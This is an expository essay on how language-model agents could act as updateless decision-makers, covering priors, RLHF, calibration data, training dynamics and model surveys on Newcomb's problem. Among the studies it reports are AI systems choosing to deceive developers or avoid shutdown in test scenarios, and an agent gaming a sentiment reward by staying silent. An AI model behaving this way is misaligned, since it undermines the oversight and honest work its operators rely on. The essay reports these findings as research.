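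The reply also questions whether the box problem is a fault in evidential reasoning. The model learned from people who knew where the prize was, and its designers then applied it to an agent that doesn't know. An evidential reasoner that properly accounted for its own ignorance would correctly answer 1/2. Philosophers call a related argument the tickle defence, which says that once an agent knows what is moving it to act, the act is no further evidence about the cause. Alice's designers could apply this by stating that she chose her policy by calculation and has heard nothing about the other driver. This would help if they could identify every fact that usually influences such a choice, which is difficult when the model learned from millions of authors.

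Conditioning on a whole policy can make the problem worse than conditioning on one action. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter define both calculations for an agent that acts repeatedly, and compare them using an example of a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may later meet a kitten. An agent that conditions only on its next action pays for the doctor. An agent that conditions on its whole policy takes its policy of not petting a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor, even though the test is worthwhile and it may never meet a kitten.

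The policy-based agent defined by Everitt and colleagues still isn't updateless, because it repeats the calculation after each observation. If it can look into the closed box in Newcomb's problem, it chooses not to, because it would take both boxes after seeing the contents. An updateless agent would do the calculation only once, so it would also keep any mistake it made about the doctor.

### When a prediction affects its own outcome

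So far the predictions have not affected the events they describe. But if the other driver uses the same language model to predict Alice, the model has to account for the effect of its own output. If it predicts that Alice will swerve, the other driver reads this and dares. Swerving is then Alice's best reply, so the prediction comes true. If it instead predicts that she will dare whatever happens, a normal driver swerves and she dares, so this prediction also comes true. Alice gets 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

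Training a model only for accuracy does not favor the prediction that is better for Alice. The designers could try to avoid the circularity by fixing each policy in the prompt, scoring it separately, and letting the other driver respond to it. That works if the other driver can see which policy they finally choose. If he has only the model's general expectation about agents like Alice, the estimate has to include a prediction of that expectation, and it may depend on what earlier models wrote about similar agents. This could become common, because later models will learn from text that earlier ones helped to produce.

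### Policies that few people have followed

The most interesting commitments for an updateless agent are often commitments hardly anyone has made. For example, few real people have paid $100 because of what a predictor would have done if a coin had landed the other way. Most text about such payments is argument among philosophers and decision theorists, so a model that continues a description of the policy may produce another argument, or one author's opinion of how the story should end.

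*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what an ideal Bayesian predictor does in unprecedented situations. The predictor has learned to imitate trusted people and, like the universal prior, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. A second system seeks reward but is limited in how far its behaviour can diverge from the imitator's predictions. This divergence is measured by KL divergence, the average evidence an observer of the system's actions would gain that it was not the imitator. Developers also use KL penalties when they train language models with rewards.

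The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Once E occurs, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while diverging from the imitator by no more than about

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function, v is a target just below the best achievable value, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The amount of training data doesn't appear, although more data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened.

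The proof takes any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and adds a clause saying that after E they seek reward instead. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until E, so no earlier observation can distinguish them. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the altered hypothesis keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight, however much data comes before E. A careful predictor therefore can't rule out behaviour that the people would never show, and a system that gains from that behaviour can exploit the probability the predictor still gives it.

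To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open base model, to simulate conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to play the teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's predictions over a conversation by a total of 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The scoring system gave empty replies a neutral half mark. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the silence had begun, Mixtral predicted more of it. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher better 89 percent of the time.

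A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and the agent used most of this smaller budget on empty replies too. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student. The result supports their claim that imitators overestimate the probability of simple, unhuman behaviour. It doesn't test the theorem directly, since Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

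The theorem is about what people will do, but the argument also applies to what will happen to them. Suppose everyone in the training text who kept an unusual promise did well, and none of them met a predictor. The text fits the hypothesis that predictors reward such people just as well as the slightly longer hypothesis that predictors punish them. The value the procedure assigns to keeping the promise will then depend mostly on how the model generalises, rather than on what the text records.

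Choosing the policy with the highest score makes these errors more harmful. Suppose the shortlist has one familiar policy worth 2, which the model estimates correctly, and 1,000 unusual policies, each worth 0. The model's estimates of the unusual policies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these estimates will typically be about 3.2, so an updateless agent will commit to that policy.

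Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. Alice's designers could adapt the idea by scoring each policy on its worst plausible forecast. If q could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, daring would score 0.4 and swerving 1, so she would swerve. If q were actually 0.2, she would average 1.2 less per meeting than if she dared, but that may be acceptable if it avoids a commitment based on a guess. Nobody yet has a practical way to build the cautious imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a collection of ordinary models to represent all the plausible hypotheses.

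### Predicting the agent and its environment together

Part of the trouble in the box problem is that the model learned about experts and not about the agent using it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent whose hypotheses include itself. Each hypothesis is a whole "universe" that predicts both the agent's actions and what it observes, and the agent updates on both:

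P(observation | history, a) = Σ P(universe | history, a) · P(observation | universe, history, a)

The agent's action can be evidence about the rest of the universe, including what a copy of the agent will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Such an agent can cooperate with its copy because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues see this kind of agent as a natural model for language-model agents, which also predict actions and observations in one sequence and may face opponents built from the same base model.

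Joint prediction can also correct a self-delusion. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to universes in which whoever opens a box knows where the prize is, and 0.1 to universes in which the opener is guessing. It then expects a prize with probability 0.95. Finding a frog in the box instead rules out every universe in which the opener knows, and the probability of a prize next time falls to 0.5. More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, including the agent itself, its predictions converge to the truth as its history grows.

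An updateless agent needs good predictions before it has any history, and this result doesn't guarantee them. Suppose the agent can either take a sure $70 or open a box that contains $100 or a frog. The prior above would value the box at $95 when its expected value is $50, so in a single round the agent would open the box. Over many rounds, its policy could include learning from the first frog, much as Alice's could include learning from a crash.

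The agent must also assign positive probability to every action it considers, because conditioning on an action with probability zero is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of uncertainty and point out that including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough to provide it. But if no other universe allows some unusual action, conditioning on that action moves all the weight to the random universe, where every outcome is equally likely.

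Finally, this agent conditions on one action at a time, given everything it has seen, so it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Meulemans and colleagues leave out policy-based versions because these are hard to formalise in their setting. To build one, designers could start from an empty history and condition on every action a policy prescribes, as Everitt and colleagues do. But a policy that fixes 100 actions, each with a predicted probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, which is far too rare to find by sampling. Describing the policy in a prompt avoids this problem, but the model's forecast for an agent described as following a policy may differ from its forecast for an agent that acts that way. For policies of two or three steps, designers could calculate both forecasts and measure the difference.

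## What does post-training do to the distribution?

Alice's designers have so far treated their language model as a text predictor, but companies usually post-train a model before deploying it as an agent. Post-training changes the model's parameters, which changes the probabilities that an updateless agent might use as its prior. For one common kind of post-training, a short calculation gives the new probabilities exactly.

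### Training with a reward and a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that training for reward alone would in the end leave a model that writes only the highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the scores perfectly captured what people want. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p₀(x) is the base model's probability for a text x and r(x) is the reward for that text, they look for the distribution p that maximises

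Σ_x p(x) · r(x) − β · KL(p, p₀)

KL here is Σ_x p(x) · log(p(x) / p₀(x)), the same divergence that Cohen and colleagues used to limit their reward-seeking system. The number β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a given divergence from the base model.

To solve this, define a new distribution

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · log(p*(x) / p₀(x)) + β · log Z. If we put this into the quantity that developers maximise, the p₀ terms cancel, leaving

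β · log Z − β · KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. The best distribution is therefore p*, so training multiplies each old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof and notes that the result was already known from earlier work on control.

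Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The second answer earns a reward of 1, the first earns nothing, and β is 0.5. The second answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, while the first stays at 0.9. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the first answer a probability of 0.55 and the second 0.45. The trained model scores about 0.25 on the developers' measure. The base model scores 0.10, and a model that always gave the second answer would score −0.15, because the penalty would exceed the reward. With a β of 0.1, the second answer's probability would rise above 0.999.

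### Is the reward evidence?

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. In the example, the odds of the second answer rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, as they would after evidence that favoured it 7.4 to one. The reading is exact when, for example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1. The trained model is then the base model conditioned on its text being inoffensive, which is a fact about the text rather than about the world.

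Suppose the two answers reply to the question "Is Alice's opponent stubborn?" The base model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1. Human raters prefer "yes" because they think it will make drivers careful, and training raises its probability to 0.45. Under the base model's probabilities, daring has an expected payoff of 3.1, and Alice commits to it. Under the trained model's, daring has an expected payoff of about −0.06, and she commits to swerving. The raters knew nothing about her opponent, so the reward changed the probability without any new evidence about whether the opponent is stubborn.

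The trained probability therefore mixes belief with preference, and Alice's calculation counts the preference twice. Her utilities already include −5 for a crash, and the raters' dislike of crashes has also raised the probability of meeting someone who would cause one. Nobody can tell from the 0.45 alone whether the base probability was 0.1 and a reward raised it, or was already 0.45 with no reward.

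Some mixing may be harmless, since the weights in Dai's original design were already part of the utility function. But Dai's designer chose those weights for that purpose, whereas raters choose between answers and may favour one for its tone or length. Korbak and colleagues also cite two projects in which the hired raters agreed with the researchers only 77 and 63 percent of the time.

Designers who knew the reward and β could reverse the calculation by dividing each trained probability by exp(r(x)/β) and renormalizing, which turns 0.55 and 0.45 back into 0.9 and 0.1. This works only if training reached the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. A model whose training stops early may be far from p*. It would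 be easier to keep a copy of the base model and read the original probabilities from it.

### Calibration before and after

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce good calibration, in which a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where it is 70 percent confident. It could predict the training text better by lowering its confidence on those questions. If that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during pretraining.

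Training for reward doesn't guarantee calibration, even when the reward is for being right. Suppose 70 percent of drivers are normal and the base model correctly gives "normal" 0.7. Developers reward each true answer with 1 and each false answer with 0, so "normal" earns 0.7 on average and "stubborn" earns 0.3. By the formula, a β of 0.5 raises the probability of "normal" to 0.84, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 0.99, so the training makes a calibrated model overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related incentive in most benchmarks, which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Developers can add a reward for calibration itself, as *CALIBER* (2026) does for the confidence a model states before and after reasoning.

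The measurements mostly agree with this account. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models with their base versions on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. It tests the post-trained versions with both plain text and the chat format that users normally see. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

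| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy, base and chat (%) | Error, base (points) | Error, post-trained, plain text (points) | Error, post-trained, chat (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 62.8 and 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 74.0 and 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 67.7 and 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 81.4 and 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 49.5 and 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
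| Gemma 3 (27) | 73.0 and 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, it added 13.1 points of calibration error, and the chat format brought the total increase to 15.8. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, depending on the measure of confidence, when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. An agent that rereads a prior it wrote might therefore trust it more than the same figure from its designers.

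Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on open-ended questions, grouping sampled answers by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. In one family built on Mistral 7B, a version trained only on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version that then went through preference training did not. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found poor calibration before preference training. They measured confidence by the average probability of an answer's tokens. On trivia questions, OLMo 2 already had a calibration error of 16.3 points after training on examples, which rose to 19.6 after preference training and 21.2 after reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and measures, so both may be right. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that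 step-by-step reasoning often spoiled calibration on mathematics questions, even in base models.

The base model's calibration is still partly recoverable after post-training. Tan and colleagues trained a linear formula to convert a post-trained model's final internal activations into those of its base model, then read the confidence from the result. For OLMo 2, this reduced the error on trivia from 21.2 points to 3.1, close to the 2.7 from running the base model itself. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction in a base model's activations that is associated with confidence can also change the confidence that the post-trained version states. However, the base model is an imperfect reference. On SQuAD, a harder set of questions, using it to score Llama 3.1's answers reduced the error only from 53 points to 30. Good calibration on trivia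 is also only weak evidence of good calibration about predictors and stubborn drivers.

### Predicting and acting

Post-training also affects how well a model predicts text in general. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and OLMo models on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with assistants. The RLHF versions predicted the text worse than their base models, even for the kind of conversations they had been post-trained for. Further training on each collection didn't close the gap.

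The RLHF models were very good at predicting their own text, giving the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. When Li and colleagues generated 100 continuations of each of 80 prompts, the most common phrase of about ten words appeared in 60 of the 100 on average. They suggest that this repetition is useful because an agent can write a long, coherent answer only if it can predict what it will do next. A predictor, however, has to preserve the uncertainty about what many different authors might write. Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size can't do both perfectly, and propose systems in which an agent model consults a separate predictor.

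An updateless agent can reasonably have a narrow distribution over its own actions. If daring is the best policy, Alice should dare every time. But a narrow distribution causes problems when her designers use the same model to forecast everyone else. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a failure of this kind to post-training. A model might correctly describe a 30 percent chance of a stubborn driver, yet write a normal driver into every continuation. Designers who scored policies by averaging continuations would then value daring at 4, although the model's description implies 1.3.

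Alice mostly needs forecasts of what others will do, and the evidence on those is more mixed. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both versions received identical prompts, the base model still predicted better about five times as often as the post-trained one. But the post-trained models predicted better by about four to one on games played only once, and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games.

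Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the answers that post-training favours. Raters approve of sensible, cooperative behaviour, which is a fair guide to how people play a simple game once but a poor guide to how they act when they have just been cheated and want revenge. If this is right, a post-trained model might better forecast a single meeting with a human driver, while the base model would better forecast ten meetings with the same driver. However, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found, across a large collection of psychology experiments, that post-training made models less similar to people in every domain. Newer base models resembled people more closely than older ones did, but post-training also reduced that resemblance more in the newer models.

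### How much of the pretrained distribution survives?

These comparisons show that post-training changes the distribution, but not how much the pretraining text still matters afterwards. Researchers can test this by changing the pretraining text and keeping the later training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion of selected text. One model received ordinary text, and a second received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

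Each model then chose between two actions in 4,174 short scenarios, where one action was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. On the scenarios that matched the synthetic documents, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent with the filtered text, 51 percent with added stories of bad behaviour and 9 percent with added stories of good behaviour. On scenarios without matching documents, the stories of good behaviour still reduced the rate from 40 to 6 percent.

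All four models then went through the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on preferences. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model now chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the one with good examples 9 percent. A large difference remained, but the order of the models changed, and the one trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. The test conditions also made differences between the models more likely to survive, because the post-training safety data mostly concerned users' misuse of AI and seldom addressed these scenarios, and there was no reinforcement learning stage.

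In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training conflicts with midtraining, an extra round of pretraining on selected documents. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign ships' crews according to a fictional charter. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice of crew was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the lowest price reduced this to 13 percent. In conversation, the two versions still recalled the charter and endorsed it about equally.

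This reversal is compatible with the idea of a pretrained prior, because a Bayesian with a strong prior against the price motive would also have come to favour it. An example that fits both motives equally well doesn't change the odds between them, so the only relevant evidence is the 164 exceptions, which all favour the price motive. If each did so by only two to one, 20 of them would be enough to overturn odds of a million to one.

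Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. In a version of Gemma 4, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the later training used ambiguous examples. When Baines and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written reasoning, midtraining raised it by only 8 points. The two motives earn the same reward on such a task, so a Bayesian would have no reason to change the odds between them. Results from companies conflict too. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korbak and others at OpenAI, in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and one by Kutasov and others at Anthropic, in which the effects could persist through reinforcement learning.

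The pretrained distribution can therefore still shape what a model knows and discusses after losing much of its influence on what the model does. If designers asked such an agent about its prior, it could give the charter's answer and then act on the price.

### Which snapshot is time zero?

An updateless agent uses its beliefs at one moment, called time zero, as its prior. A language-model agent has at least four candidates for time zero: the untrained network, the base model, the post-trained model, and the start of a conversation, after the operator's instructions but before the user's first message. Each after the first is roughly a posterior relative to the one before it, although reward accounts for part of the change in post-training. When the agent compares policies, it takes as given only what it learned before time zero.

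Counterfactual mugging shows the difference. The coin has landed heads, and the agent may first learn this at any of four points. Assume that it fully believes the report and would assign heads a probability of one half without it.

| Time zero | Learns of heads in pretraining | In post-training | In the operator's instructions | In a user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
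| Base model | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Post-trained model | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Start of conversation | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

An earlier time zero lets the agent keep more bargains that look good ex ante, but it also makes the agent take seriously more possibilities that later evidence has ruled out. If time zero is set before any training, everything is open, including the laws of physics and whether the agent lives in Lizard World. Designers couldn't use the untrained network's output directly as a prior, because its random parameters spread probability almost evenly over all tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, any ten-token sentence has a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁰ regardless of its meaning. Designers would instead need a prior over everything that training could turn the network into, which they can't calculate.

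The base model has little uncertainty about what its training text reports. It is uncertain about later events, about anything nobody wrote about, and about who is speaking, because its text comes from millions of authors. Suppose the predictor can predict only AI systems, and nothing in its request shows whether the recipient is one. If the base model gives a 0.05 chance that the recipient is an AI, paying is worth 0.05 × $450 − 0.95 × $50, or −$25, because humans who pay on heads get nothing on tails. The agent would therefore refuse. A post-trained model has learned that it is an AI, so under its distribution paying is worth the full $450.

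Choosing the post-trained model as time zero fixes the agent's role in its prior, but also the raters' preferences. Choosing the start of a conversation also fixes details such as the date, the operator's business and any notes from earlier sessions. Two copies of the same model could then make opposite commitments because their operators wrote different instructions. An opponent would have to know those instructions to predict either copy, and an operator could change a commitment by editing a sentence.

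The base model is the easiest of the four to defend, because it is well informed and no rater has rewarded its answers. But its developers' preferences still affect it. When Tice and colleagues added their stories of well-behaved AI only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, the finished model's choices changed almost as much as when they added them throughout. Developers who select text to shape a model's behaviour also shape its predictions of how AI systems behave, and Alice may need those predictions if the other driver is an AI.

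## Do trained models choose as updateless agents would?

A prior and a time zero determine which policy an updateless agent should follow, but a trained model may not follow that policy. Developers train language-model agents with rewards rather than writing their decision rules by hand, so whether a trained model would pay in counterfactual mugging depends on how the training assigns credit for those rewards.

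### What does training reward?

Suppose a model pays with probability a when the coin lands heads. On tails, the predictor runs a copy of the model and hands over $1,000 only if the copy agrees to pay. The model's average winnings are

0.5 × (−$100 × a) + 0.5 × ($1,000 × a) = $450 × a

The best policy is therefore to pay every time, and any increase in a is an improvement.

Policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, doesn't calculate this average. It has the model act many times, and makes each action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the software multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability changes with a. For paying, that rate is 1/a. The model pays in a fraction 0.5 × a of all rounds, so the average push on a is

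0.5 × a × (−$100) × (1/a) = −$50

Refusing earns nothing, so it adds nothing to the sum. On tails the model takes no action, so the software has no action to credit with the $1,000. Winnings rise by $450 for each unit of a, but training follows a slope of −50, so a falls and the model learns to refuse.

The missing $500 comes from the answer given by the predictor's copy of the model. Ordinary training software leaves it out because it treats the predictor as part of the environment. If the software recorded the copy's answer as one of the model's own actions and credited that action with the prize, it would add 0.5 × a × $1,000 × (1/a) = $500, bringing the total to the correct $450.

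The effect of reward training also depends on how often the model pays at the start. A network usually computes a score and converts it into a probability, and the push on that score is −$50 × a × (1 − a). This is −12.5 when a is 0.5, but only about −0.5 when a is 0.99. The push is zero for a model that always pays, because it never refuses during training and so never gets the higher reward from saving $100. If pretraining produced a model that almost always pays, reward training might take a long time to change it.

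Selection among whole policies has the opposite effect. Suppose developers make several variants of a model, play each against the predictor for many tosses, and keep the ones that earn the most. A variant with an a of 0.8 averages $360 per toss and one with an a of 0.2 averages $90, so the developers keep the variants that pay more often. Selection favors paying only if the scores include the tails rounds and the predictor examines the variant that is playing. If the scores included only heads rounds, the variants that pay most often would rank lowest.

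### Learners that value actions

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action in each situation, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. The paper studies environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. In one example, a self-driving car compares careful days with aggressive ones. Careful driving looks better because other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Once they know the car is careful every day, they cut it off, and careful driving no longer works as well as it did in the trial.

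In their version of Newcomb's problem, the best action for a given policy differs from the action the best policy would choose. If the agent takes only the closed box (one-boxes) with probability p, one-boxing earns 10p on average and taking both boxes (two-boxing) earns 10p + 5. Two-boxing is better by 5 for any fixed p. But the policy's average payoff is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

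Bell and colleagues showed that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available to an agent with that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. Counterfactual mugging also fits their framework, with the reward on tails depending on what the policy does on heads. Once the coin lands heads, paying is $100 worse than refusing, so refusing is the only ratifiable policy.

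The theorem does not rule out trained agents that choose as updateless agents would. A learner that stops exploring can remain a one-boxer, much as the model that always pays is never corrected. According to earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite, learners that assign values to whole policies settle on the best policy they consider. The details of the predictor also matter. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that unmodified learners reached the solution with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. A distinction that Bell and colleagues draw may explain this result. If the predictor foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, and not just the probability of each act, the reward depends only on the act, and an ordinary learner will find that one-boxing earns more.

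The reward may also come from a judge instead of the game. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed Agency*, analyses an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, and finds that both the agent's own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate scores can guide its behaviour. Suppose the overseer reads transcripts of heads rounds and scores each decision by its ex ante value, giving 450 for paying and 0 for refusing. The push on a is then 0.5 × 450, or +225, so the same algorithm that trained the model to refuse now trains it to pay. Post-training that relies on human or AI judges could therefore pass on the judges' views about decision theory, even unintentionally.

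### What models say about Newcomb's problem

Most evidence about how real models choose comes from asking them. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released DTBench, a collection of questions about decision problems like Newcomb's. Some have correct answers and test whether a model can work out what a theory recommends. Another 130 test the model's attitudes, and researchers can score each answer as agreeing with evidential decision theory (EDT) only, causal decision theory (CDT) only, both, or neither. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), the original study found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to one-box.

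Later informal surveys found no disagreement among models. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), jacktlab asked nine models from seven developers about Newcomb's problem, and all nine chose one box, though Mistral Small had to be pressed for an answer. In early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reported the same result for the then-current versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen.

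One-boxing isn't a sign of updatelessness, however. The agent in Newcomb's problem chooses before it sees what is in the closed box, so it has nothing to update on, and ordinary EDT also recommends one box. DTBench doesn't test for updatelessness either. One of its developers has said that they would like to add it as a dimension but that it is not a priority. A model could therefore get a perfect EDT score on the attitude questions and still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

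The 2026 survey also asked whether the models would still take one box if the closed box could contain only $1,001 instead of $1 million, with $1,000 still visible in the other. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth $1,001 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 × p + $2,001 × (1 − p). One-boxing is better only when p is above 2,001/2,002, or about 99.95 percent. With $1 million in the box, p only has to be above 50.05 percent.

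Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Gemini kept its answer but became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again. DeepSeek assumed 99 percent accuracy and calculated that one-boxing was worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. Grok calculated the same figures but still took one box. Claude replied that the logical structure hadn't changed and called the temptation to switch a mistake.

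The survey treats Grok's answer as the more principled one. By the standard of updateless choice, DeepSeek's is better, because the best policy at 99 percent accuracy is to take both boxes. Claude's answer would be right if it assumed a practically perfect predictor. That defense doesn't apply to Grok's, because Grok's own calculation had already shown that one-boxing was worth less. A preference for one-boxing that ignores the odds seems to reflect how famous that answer is more than any calculation.

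DeepSeek's switch has another possible explanation, from a comment by Brian Tomasik on an earlier survey. Someone unsure which decision theory is right might take one box as a hedge, since the choice costs $1,000 if CDT is right and gains $999,000 if it is wrong. Even an agent that gave CDT a 90 percent chance of being right would gain 0.1 × $999,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = $99,000 on average by taking one box. With $1,001 in the box, one-boxing gains at most $1, so there is little reason to hedge. The survey also asked each model only a few times, in conversations that included earlier questions, so single answers may not be typical.

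It then tested the models on the smoking lesion problem, which separates EDT from some of its rivals. In this problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. Every model that answered chose to smoke, Kimi with low confidence. One-boxing and smoking together fit functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of updateless decision theory that treats a choice as the output of a function that copies of the agent and predictors of its behaviour may also compute. They also fit an evidential reasoner who accepts the tickle defence.

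### Training Kimi against copies of itself

The surveys record what models say after training that nobody designed with decision theory in mind. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's training and then asked it the questions. They gave Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one-shot games against another instance of itself with the same prompt. Each instance got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. In half of the 32 prompts, the lone defector got 10 points instead of 2.

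The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "twin". Some were stories, such as one in which two market stallholders each had to hold or cut their prices. Others hid the choice in a harmless task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counted as cooperation. Kimi still reliably recognised the structure.

At each step, the researchers had Kimi answer each prompt 16 times. They scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15, and reinforced it by the difference between its score and the group's average. Suppose 14 of the answers cooperate and 2 defect. A cooperator meets 13 cooperators and 2 defectors and scores (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. A defector meets 14 cooperators and 1 defector and scores 28/15, or 1.87. The group's average is 0.875, so training makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely.

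The same thing happens with any other mixture, because a defector always gets a higher grade than a cooperator in its own group. If all 16 make the same choice, their grades are equal and the model doesn't change. Training therefore moves the model from a policy that yields 1 point per game towards one that yields 0. As in counterfactual mugging, training credits the sampled action but not the policy's effect on everyone else who follows it. This experiment used a policy-gradient method, a type that Bell and colleagues left to later work.

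Kimi's behaviour settled after 70 steps. In a sample from the first step of the market-stall game, it reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice, and it held its price. By the last step, it acknowledged that the other vendor was identical but called slashing its price the dominant strategy, and it did so.

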